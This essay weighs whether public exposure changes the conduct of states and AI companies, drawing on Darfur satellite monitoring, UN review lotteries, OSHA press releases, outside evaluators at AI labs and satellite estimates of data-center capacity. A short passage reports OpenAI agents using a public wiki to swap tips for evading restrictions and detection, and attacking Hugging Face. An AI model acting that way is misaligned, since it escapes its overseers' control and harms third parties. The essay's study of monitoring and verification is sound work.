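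Researchers could find such villages in satellite archives. A study published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015) examined 2,666 villages in Darfur and found with high confidence that attackers had burned 1,757 of them, or 66%. For each one, it recorded when the village was last intact and when it first appeared burned. Comparing this 66% with Amnesty's four in 12 doesn't show that watching halved the risk, because the 66% covers several years of war, while Amnesty's figure covers 15 months and only villages that had survived until 2007. The archive method also misses villages that attackers wrecked without burning, as eyewitnesses described around the town of Kutum.

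Two other problems would remain. A peacekeeping force run by the UN and the African Union took over in Darfur at the start of 2008, just as Amnesty's count begins, and it may have protected some villages more than others. Militias could also have avoided a watched village and attacked its neighbor. If three attacks moved this way, the watched group would have three fewer and the comparison group three more, so the project would appear to have prevented violence it had only displaced.

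Grant Gordon, a political scientist, studied the project as part of a dissertation, *Monitoring conflict to deter violence*. His results are available only second-hand. *A Rights-based Approach to Information in Humanitarian Assistance* (Scarnecchia, Raymond and colleagues, 2017) cites a March 2016 paper by Gordon as showing that violence against the watched villages later increased. It adds that Sudan's government deliberately targeted these villages after the project ended. It does not give the size of the increase or identify the villages Gordon used for comparison.

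If Gordon's comparison was sound, this is a serious warning about temporary monitoring, because attackers can wait until it stops. However, a count of attacks isn't evidence of motive, so it can't show that the government chose these villages deliberately. Scarnecchia and colleagues were arguing for stricter rules on humanitarian data, so the finding helped their case. But one of them, Nathaniel Raymond, had led the analysts at the Satellite Sentinel Project and had little to gain from evidence that such work causes harm.

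Nelson and Hernandez-Moreno conducted 31 interviews with Amnesty's staff and partners about its satellite projects. Most respondents felt that the images could not deter abuses, but thought they helped in calling for accountability.

### A lottery for human rights reviews

Random choice solves the selection problem because it doesn't depend on how abusive a government is. In *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, Schmidt (2025) found such a lottery in the Universal Periodic Review, the series of UN human rights reviews that Terman also studied. The state under review sends a delegation to Geneva, where other governments question it for three and a half hours and make an average of about 150 recommendations. Human rights groups submit reports beforehand and lobby the diplomats.

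On 21 September 2007 the UN Human Rights Council drew lots to decide the order in which countries would be reviewed, with a quota for each region in every session. Later rounds have kept that order, so a country's review year depends mostly on luck. But a rule required 56 states that were serving on the Council, or about to join it, to have their first review during their term. Switzerland and Colombia also volunteered to go early, and Haiti moved to the end of the first round after its 2010 earthquake. Schmidt argues that the rule for Council members was unrelated to their human rights practices, because it came after they had joined. These 56 states tend to have larger populations, which he adjusts for in his main estimates.

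He then compared review years with other years for UN members from 2008 to 2020.

| Outcome | Years without a review | Review years |
|---|---|---|
| The government grants an amnesty to political opponents | 2.43% | 4.44% |
| It begins trying officials for human rights abuses, having had no such trials the year before | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| It creates a truth commission | 1.55% | 0.21% |
| Respect for human rights, torture and political killings | | No measurable difference |

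The proportional changes are large but are based on few events. With roughly 470 review years in the data, the differences amount to about nine extra amnesties worldwide in 13 years and about 22 extra countries starting trials. Only one truth commission began in a review year, when about seven would have been normal. The study also counts every amnesty the same, whether it frees many prisoners or only a few.

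To check whether luck could explain these results, Schmidt simulated the lottery 10,000 times and estimated the effect of each fictitious schedule. The result for amnesties held up even in the strictest version of this test, which kept the 56 Council members' real dates and reshuffled only the others. The results for trials and truth commissions were strong when all the dates could vary but less secure in the strictest version, so the amnesty result is the most reliable of the three.

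Schmidt argues that governments under review take steps that make them look good and avoid those that could reveal more abuse. A government can release an opponent with an order, but a truth commission spends years collecting evidence against the state. This would explain why trials and truth commissions, both ways of dealing with past crimes, moved in opposite directions. He infers this motive partly from a very small number of commissions. The pattern was clearest for amnesties and truth commissions in countries with weak courts, where leaders can act quickly on their own.

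He found no improvement in torture or killing, but also no backlash. In his view, a few months of diplomatic embarrassment cannot fix badly trained police or make distant security units obey. The changes he did find appeared in the review year, with no clear sign of them in the three years before or after. So there is no clear evidence that governments just moved an amnesty forward from the following year, although a small dip afterward would be hard to detect because amnesties are so rare.

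The lottery can't show whether the existence of the reviews deters torture, because it only allows a comparison between being reviewed this year and being reviewed in another year. Every state knows that its turn will come. If the prospect of review made governments torture less all the time, torture would be equally low in review years and other years, and the study would find no effect.

Schmidt's individual cases are less convincing than his statistics. During Israel's review in October 2013, its delegation said that Israel would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. The timing suggests the review mattered, but diplomacy may explain why the release happened at all. The United States had helped broker an earlier release, and Israel described the new one as a confidence-building measure in its talks with the Palestinians. Schmidt also mentions nine trials of officials that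 Pakistan began in 2010, but that was two years from its nearest reviews, in 2008 and 2012, and his statistics show no effect at that distance.

Open-source analysts usually expose a government without warning, so it has less time to prepare a concession than it does before these reviews. There is also no fixed meeting at which other states demand an answer. Schmidt's results suggest that researchers should look separately for quick, easy concessions and for new secrecy after an exposure, since a single score for good behavior could obscure both.

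### Information with and without enforcement

Environmental researchers can measure smoke and tree cover from space whether or not anyone publicizes the problem. This makes it easier to test whether information changes behavior by itself or only when somebody enforces a rule.

The US embassy in Beijing began posting readings of fine-particle air pollution on Twitter in 2008, and American embassies in other cities later did the same. In *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*, Jha and La Nauze (2022) compared cities that gained an embassy monitor with cities that did not. They used satellite-based estimates of pollution, which local officials could not lower by tampering with their own monitors. Pollution fell by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic meter after the embassies began publishing, even though an embassy can't fine a foreign factory. This is a substantial drop, since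 the World Health Organization recommends an annual average of no more than 5.

Information from a publisher with no power to punish can therefore change conditions in another country. But in that case local governments could regulate polluters, and residents who breathed the air had a strong reason to demand it. Very few people have a similar reason to complain about a missile silo in an empty desert.

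Public deforestation alerts had more mixed results. *The impact of near-real-time deforestation alerts across the tropics* (Moffette and colleagues, 2021) studied a free system that uses satellite images to flag newly cleared forest. In African countries, the probability of deforestation fell by 18% in places where people had subscribed to the alerts, compared with the average for earlier years. It found no such effect in South America or Asia, and alerts evidently do little where nobody is ready to use them. People choose whether to subscribe, so some of the African places may already have had more active rangers or campaigners.

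Since 2004 Brazil's government has used a satellite system called DETER to detect clearing in the Amazon and alert the federal environmental agency, whose officers can impose fines and seize equipment. Officers go where clearing is worst, so simply comparing areas with more and less enforcement would be misleading. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, got around this by using cloud cover, which blocked the satellites' view. Cloudier areas received less enforcement for reasons unrelated to how much loggers wanted to cut, and they lost more forest as a result. Rain could also affect clearing directly, so the researchers adjusted for the weather.

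That study measures alerts and enforcement together, but later events in Brazil help separate them. The alerts continued after Jair Bolsonaro became president in 2019, but his government weakened enforcement, and deforestation in the Amazon reached a 15-year high in 2021. Like any before-and-after comparison, this one can't rule out other causes, and Bolsonaro also encouraged farming and mining in the forest. Still, the large rise in clearing while the alerts were operating suggests that they were not enough to protect the forest.

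### How researchers could test open-source exposure

The Brazilian method could be adapted to test whether exposure changes state behavior. Some secret sites stay hidden longer because clouds happen to cover them when a satellite passes. Researchers could compare sites that had clear skies early in construction with sites that did not. If cloud cover is unrelated to how much a state values a site, any difference in the share of sites later abandoned would be due to earlier discovery.

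To estimate what would have happened without exposure, researchers would need a list of sites that includes those no analyst ever publicized. News-based data can't provide one. *Advancing conflict research and response through satellite-derived data* (Sticher, Bara and colleagues, 2026) explains that journalists and other observers cover some places much more than others, whereas satellites collect images regardless of what is newsworthy. Researchers can search the image archives years later and measure what happened at both publicized and unpublicized sites.

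But archives have gaps too. Many of the sharpest images exist only because a customer ordered them, so they are most plentiful for places that already interested somebody. Satellites that photograph everywhere on a regular schedule avoid this problem, though their free images are usually less detailed. Searching images automatically also creates false alarms. *Toward the remote monitoring of armed conflicts* (Sticher, Wegner and Pfeifle, 2023) gives the example of a program that finds every destroyed building but wrongly flags 5% of intact ones. If one building in 1,000 has been destroyed, a person must check about 51 alerts for each one that was destroyed.

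Cloud cover may not be a good way to estimate what would have happened without exposure. Radar satellites see through clouds, and satellites that pass almost daily will soon get a clear view of a site that takes years to build. China's missile silos are in a desert, where clouds would delay discovery by days at most. Clouds could matter more for attacks on villages, which can be over within hours. But in Darfur clouds come with the rainy season, when fighters' trucks get stuck, so fewer attacks in cloudy weeks could reflect bad roads. Clouds also block some government satellites, so the test might measure the effect of spies finding a site rather than the added effect of publication.

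Publication dates could better isolate the effect of publicity. Some reports happen to come out on the same day as an earthquake or an election and get little attention. Foreign governments can still read them, so comparing them with similar reports published on quiet days would show how much news coverage matters. The comparison should leave out reports that analysts deliberately held for a quiet day, because those probably contain their most important findings.

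A better method would be to choose at random which reports to publish first. An organization with 40 finished reports could draw lots to publish 20 now and the rest in six months. People who did not know which reports were public could then examine new images of all 40 sites. This would be reasonable for missile bases that take years to build, but delaying a warning about an imminent massacre to improve a study would be indefensible.

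Even if a lottery decided which sites to expose, researchers would need far more sites than analysts usually have. If states abandoned 10% of unexposed sites and 20% of exposed ones, researchers would need about 200 sites in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they relied on cloud cover instead of a lottery, and clouds changed whether analysts exposed a site in only one case out of four, they would need more than 2,000 sites in each group.

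Sites that belong to the same government are also not independent cases. A report on one North Korean missile base can help the army hide the others, including those whose reports have not yet been published. Those bases would then no longer show what happens without exposure. A lottery among countries would reduce this problem, but only a few countries are building secret missile bases, so the sample would be small.

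## Whether AI companies respond to exposure more than states do

The effect of exposure is easier to measure for companies than for states, because regulators inspect thousands of similar workplaces every year, including many that nobody has publicized.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

In May 2009 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a fixed amount, $40,000 in most regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to get around the selection problem. A factory fined $41,000 was probably very similar to one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release.

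Johnson then looked at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 km, whose managers were likely to see the story in a local newspaper or trade magazine. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) found that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at each of these neighbors, a drop of 73 percent. An OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site by only 28 to 48 percent. Neighboring workplaces also had fewer serious accidents. The published version estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The draft's estimate was 40 or more, so the exact figure is less reliable than the finding that publicity helped.

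This is good evidence of deterrence, because the neighbors improved before anyone had exposed them. But OSHA was publicizing violations it had already fined, so managers may have read the press releases as a sign that inspectors were cracking down. Johnson's evidence points more to pressure from workers, since neighbors improved substantially where labor unions were strong and not at all where they were weak. This suggests that publicity worked when employees could use it to demand safer conditions or higher pay. According to an American Economic Association summary, the decline of unions and local newspapers may weaken the effect.

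Johnson also cites a 2005 study of environmental inspections. When an inspection ended in a fine, violations fell across the state, but inspections without a fine had no detectable effect.

### Reasons to expect more or less from AI companies

An AI company is vulnerable in ways that a state is not. Courts can order it to pay damages, and regulators can refuse it a permit. Customers can switch to a rival's model, and investors may pay less for its shares. Its researchers are scarce and can quickly find other jobs, so they may have bargaining power like that of the union members in Johnson's study. A company also cannot veto a penalty the way Russia did in the UN Security Council.

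However, a company that holds back alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. If exposure persuades it to delay a model, its customers may buy a competitor's. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse.

Companies also control most of the evidence. A satellite can photograph a data center but can't show how a model behaves in training, so outsiders often depend on what the developer publishes. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission about Anthropic's safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Public attention may also move on before a company has done what it promised.

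### Exposure without legal force

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and anyone who signed could not mention the agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents containing those terms and his signature. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise.

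No court or regulator had forced OpenAI to do this. The agreements had kept employees from learning about them, so the story gave employees new information about their own pay. In the cost condition, *V* was small because the agreements were worth little to OpenAI's business, and the staff could impose a large *C* because OpenAI needed to keep them and recruit others. There is no public sign that OpenAI has brought the terms back.

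The effect of exposure on safety testing is less certain. In April 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said OpenAI had given it relatively little time to test the new o3 and o4-mini models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. It later arranged a broad set of outside tests for GPT-5, but it might have done so without the criticism, because it says it had supported such tests since GPT-4.

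In September 2026, outside researchers exposed a more serious case. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, made to a programming wiki in May and June. The agents used the site to exchange tips for evading restrictions and detection. After the researchers published their findings, OpenAI said it was investigating, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* (Bonifacic, 2026).

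The researchers could expose this incident because the agents had left the evidence on someone else's public website. If the agents had exchanged the same tips on OpenAI's own servers, outsiders would probably have learned about it only from OpenAI or one of its employees. It is unclear how long OpenAI had known. Stanciuc writes that the edits went undetected until late August, while Nolan (2026) says in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode.

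OpenAI responded within days, but an investigation is a much smaller change than dropping a contract. The incident may have mattered more by adding to the growing pressure on the whole industry that month.

### Exposure backed by a law, permit or lawsuit

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began powering a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines that had no air pollution permits. Local officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed none. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents residents, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. The city's mayor said only 15 were running. Thermal images then showed heat coming from 33.

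In June the center told xAI that it planned to sue under the Clean Air Act on behalf of the civil rights group NAACP. In July the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. The local chamber of commerce had already announced that xAI would remove about half of its turbines as the site received more power from the grid.

The images made it hard to claim that most of the turbines were idle, but the permit gave officials a way to limit them, while also legalizing the 15 that xAI had asked for. The company needed less gas power once it had a better grid connection, so it might have removed some turbines anyway. It also installed more across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators allowed temporary turbines to run without a permit for up to a year. Like the militias that might have avoided the villages Amnesty watched in Darfur, xAI could move the activity to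 a place with weaker enforcement.

Regulators got a faster response in January 2026, after users of Musk's social network X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real women and children. Users and journalists publicized the images, and X at first limited image generation to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation that could have led to a large fine. Within days, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. But journalists who tested Grok in February found that it still sometimes made sexualized images, even when told that the people pictured had not consented.

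Two disputes over pirated books show what the law adds to public exposure. In 2023, The Atlantic published a searchable list of pirated books that AI developers had used to train their models. In March 2025 it published another, covering a much larger collection used by Meta, the owner of Facebook. Authors protested outside Meta's London office. Meta argued that its use of the books was legal, and in June 2025 a judge ruled in its favor because the authors who had sued had not shown that this use harmed the market for their work. Meta announced no change in how it collected books.

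Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books. In the same month, a different judge ruled that training on books could be legal but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Facing a trial with potentially enormous damages, Anthropic agreed in September to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each book covered, and to destroy the pirated files.

The public knew that Anthropic and Meta had both used pirated books, and authors were angry at both companies. Anthropic paid because it had lost an important ruling and might owe far more after a trial. Meta, which had won its ruling, paid nothing.

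### Whether public rankings improved

Researchers have also tried to pressure AI companies by scoring them repeatedly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. For the AI Safety Index, experts grade companies' safety practices using public information and questionnaires such as those in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

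| Ranking | First edition | Second edition | Third edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, average score | 37 (October 2023) | 58 (May 2024) | about 40 (December 2025) |
| Safety index (dates of editions) | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C |
| xAI | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

Transparency scores rose sharply and then fell most of the way back. Part of the rise came from companies sending the researchers information they had not previously published. The third edition used tougher criteria and covered a different group of companies, so the fall does not prove that each company became more secretive. But the earlier improvement was not enough to meet the higher standard.

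Safety grades improved more steadily, but most of the improvement came between the first two editions, and the criteria changed here as well. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems much more capable than today's. Governments under UN review found it easier to grant an amnesty than to stop torture, and companies may likewise find it easier to publish a policy or fill in a questionnaire than to work out how to control such systems.

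Self-reported answers can also leave out important limits. In the July 2025 survey, OpenAI cited METR's work on o3 as part of "an additional layer of validation for key risks." Three months earlier, METR had complained about how little time it had for that work.

Neither ranking has an unranked group for comparison. Companies were also preparing for new rules in Europe and California during these years, which could explain some of the improvement.

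### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both companies let outside evaluators work in their offices, although no law required it. This is a useful test because the evaluators could see evidence that outsiders normally cannot.

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called on governments to make other companies do the same. Altman pledged that day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

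The timing suggests that outside pressure mattered. Earlier that week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, had resigned from Anthropic and accused them of "gambling with our lives." Several Anthropic employees publicly supported him. The wiki incident had become public the week before, and Nolan reports that American politicians were discussing urgent regulation. Both companies then signed a White House agreement that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

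Amodei gave different reasons. He said that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that he was alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI itself had disclosed the attack in July, and Amodei could have had either concern without a public scandal.

Both companies had also given evaluators unusual access before September. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. The companies were therefore already moving toward deeper outside review before Coxon resigned.

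Anthropic could gain commercially as well. It was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). A reputation for safety could attract investors, and rules that slowed its rivals might protect its lead. Anthropic therefore had less to lose from the plan than a company that was behind, though this does not make Amodei's concern insincere.

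Outside pressure probably determined when the companies made these promises and how ambitious they sounded. The earlier pilot suggests that some form of access would have continued without the September scandals. OpenAI also had reason to act because refusing would have made it look less safe than its main competitor.

### What the evaluators can publish

The companies became more cautious when they had to agree on terms. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over publication for fear of leaking trade secrets. They wanted strict control until at least 5 October (Stan, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, 2026), but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to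 have moved on. The story appeared on 13 October, so its publication did not cause that shift, though reporters' earlier questions might have helped.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started work. Six METR employees received workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

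The first results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they must trust METR's judgment of it, as they had to trust the Yale lab when it withheld images of El Nahud.

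OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organizations on 16 November. The terms differ from what Anthropic gave METR:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it may publicly explain the limits on its work.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access is not comparable to an employee's. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings.
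- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make them safer.

Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluations, noting that "no one was forcing OpenAI" to allow them, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House agreement, which had looser terms than the pledge. By November, OpenAI had kept part of its promise, and the most visible gap was in the access it gave.

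It is too early to know whether these changes will last. OpenAI's pilots are short, although Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in 2027. No law stops either company from ending the access or choosing friendlier evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or their findings have little influence on decisions.

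Amodei has since proposed legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A law could make access permanent and require it of companies that have promised nothing, but its effect would depend on the details. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October, would have overridden many state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, as he wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

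### How companies compare with states

AI companies seem to respond faster than states, at least when the concession is small. OpenAI changed its exit agreements in a week, while Iran took more than a year after the exposure of Natanz to suspend enrichment. But suspending enrichment was a much larger concession. A fairer comparison for the exit agreements might be a government releasing a political prisoner, which is also a small concession.

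Law explains the largest and most concrete changes. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion after a court ruled against it, while Russia has paid nothing for MH17 despite rulings from two international bodies. The main difference is enforcement, because an American court can seize a company's assets and the company cannot withdraw from the court's authority. The OSHA study fits this pattern, since the press releases came from an agency that could inspect and fine employers.

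Exposure alone worked best when employees had both a reason to object and the power to leave. It changed much less when the main victims were outsiders, such as authors whose books Meta had used. A government AI project could be even harder to influence, because it might have no customers or investors and could punish staff who spoke out.

None of these cases shows exposure leading a company to stop developing more capable AI, which is a leading AI company's closest equivalent to a state's most valued weapons program. In September Amodei called for slower progress, but he asked other companies and governments to join him, and Anthropic's immediate commitment was to admit evaluators. The evaluators may find reasons to delay a particular model, but they have no power to stop it under current arrangements.

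## What public monitoring of AI data centers could reveal and deter

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, a government running a secret AI project probably would not let evaluators in, so outsiders would have to start with its buildings. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites use as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years. That gives civilian analysts time to find them, as it did with China's missile silos. But analysts cannot tell from overhead images what the computers inside are doing.

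### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI's progress, keeps a public database of AI data centers. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

Cooling units are the most useful evidence of how much power a data center draws, because the electricity its chips use turns into heat. Analysts count and measure the units and their fans, then use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1,500 MW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

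Permits can also show what a company plans to build. In the United States, data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often names the owner and includes blueprints. Many other countries publish less.

Satellite images are useful for checking developers' claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, although an image from that month showed unfinished foundations. The report finds satellite images less useful for finding unknown data centers or tracking activity at finished ones.

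### Estimating the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. For Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the campus's capacity in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the north zone have too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, which left four buildings that could house them. Three of the four showed signs of operation, such as the colored "ghosts" that moving cooling fans leave in satellite images.

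Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, adds an adjustment for empty racks and a figure for current power use. The table shows the steps together. IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of four buildings | Estimated from their cooling equipment | 286 MW of IT power |
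| Allowance for empty racks | 286 MW × about 76% | About 216 MW |
| Buildings now running | Leave out the fourth building, about 46 MW | 170 MW |
| Number of chips | 170 MW ÷ about 1,500 watts per chip, including its share of other equipment | About 113,000 |
| Computing capacity | 105,000 newer chips × 0.76, plus a little for 8,000 older ones | About 81,000 H100-equivalents |

The world's largest AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its capacity at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger has about 7% as much.

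Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger. That is 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's capacity, if the figure for Colossus 2 is right.

Estimating power from cooling equipment adds some uncertainty, since Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only 80% of the time. The type of chip matters even more, and the analysts inferred it from Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened. Colossus 2 has about 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 476 at Horinger. If Horinger used the same Nvidia chips as Colossus 2, its 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 18% of Colossus 2's total. Huawei has good reason to use its own chips in its own data center, but analysts would have much less evidence about which chips an unidentified government site uses.

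### What stays hidden

The owner of a data center may not be its user. Anthropic, for example, rents computing capacity at Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX. Satellite images could not have shown the rental, or whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

A country may also use data centers abroad. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, cites a South China Morning Post report that China has remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centers in 2026. That is 12 times Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. Developers can spread training over several sites, too. Data Center Frontier, an American trade publication, describes how Microsoft links campuses hundreds of miles apart into a single system for training models.

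Better algorithms are even harder to detect, because they let a developer do more with the same chips. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some of these were among the world's most capable models when they came out.

Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about 18 days if training used 40% of its peak speed. Its 81,000 H100-equivalents have a peak speed of 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second. Over four months, a developer could do the same training with only about 12,000 H100-equivalents. That hardware would use about 10 MW at Colossus 2's efficiency or 25 MW at Horinger's. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 MW.

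To produce a leading model, a government with a 25 MW building would also need Anthropic's methods and skilled researchers, who would need computing power for experiments as well as for the final training run. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the largest may have used more. But backslashN is right that the disclosure is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring every computer cluster big enough to train a dangerous model.

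Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold. Anthropic supported 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A lower threshold would cover more models and could work well for companies that must report their training runs, but it would make satellite monitoring of a secretive state much harder, because 10^25 operations over four months would take only 1 to 2.5 MW.

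### What would a hidden project cost a state?

No treaty currently limits AI training, no international inspector can demand entry to an AI data center, and there is no agreed penalty for hiding one. In the cost condition, *C* is therefore close to zero unless another government decides to act on its own.

The United States has some power to punish countries for secret AI projects because it controls exports of advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates gained permission to buy such chips in November 2025 and could lose it if analysts found a secret project there. China has less to lose because American export controls already restrict its access.

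An agreement could raise *C*. Suppose a secret AI project is worth 10 to a government, and the penalty for violating the agreement is 12. If the government built one enormous site with a 95% chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be 11.4, more than the project is worth, so the government would hold back.

Now suppose the government used 20 small sites, each with a 10% chance of discovery. If discoveries were independent, analysts would have an 88% chance of finding at least one, so the expected penalty would be about 10.5, still enough to deter the project. But finding a site doesn't prove a violation. If inspectors could establish what the computers were doing at only half of the discovered sites, the chance of proving at least one violation would fall to 64% and the expected penalty to 7.7, so the government would go ahead.

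Spreading the project out therefore helps the government mainly by making each site look ordinary. But the sites need fast connections, more people would know about them, and one leaked supply contract could expose several at once.

### Proposals for verifying an agreement

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance to find hidden data centers, and five include whistleblower protections. According to the paper, the proposals do not address whether their measures would still work as violations require less computing.

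Most of the proposed detection work could fall to governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists satellites under national intelligence operations. According to the paper, states could use them to detect data centers in less than a year, but the images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Infrared images could help show that a data center is running, and sensors that detect underground construction could make a buried one riskier to build. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train large models at sea and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal the site.

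*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that civilian analysts could use news reports, social media posts and other open sources to reveal hidden construction, especially if inspectors could then visit suspect sites, as they did at Natanz. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one layer of verification and notes that the IAEA already has an imagery team.

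Other proposals concern what happens inside a known data center. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log how they use every chip, let auditors check the logs, and publish the totals. In their example, research that makes models more capable falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20% during a slowdown. They think companies could evade simple logs, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how companies allocate their computing, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

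OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures, but pretraining loss does not capture what models learn later through reinforcement learning. Civilian analysts could not use satellite images to check pretraining loss or the published logs, but they could compare a company's declared chips with the cooling and power at its sites, which might reveal a large facility missing from its records.

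### Monitoring without a treaty

Public estimates could be useful even before anyone signs a treaty, because without them governments may race to match capacity that does not exist. In January 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that images suggested the site had only 350 MW of cooling. If a Chinese site's capacity were similarly exaggerated, American officials could rush a model into use. The Horinger estimate gives them a reason to be skeptical of such claims.

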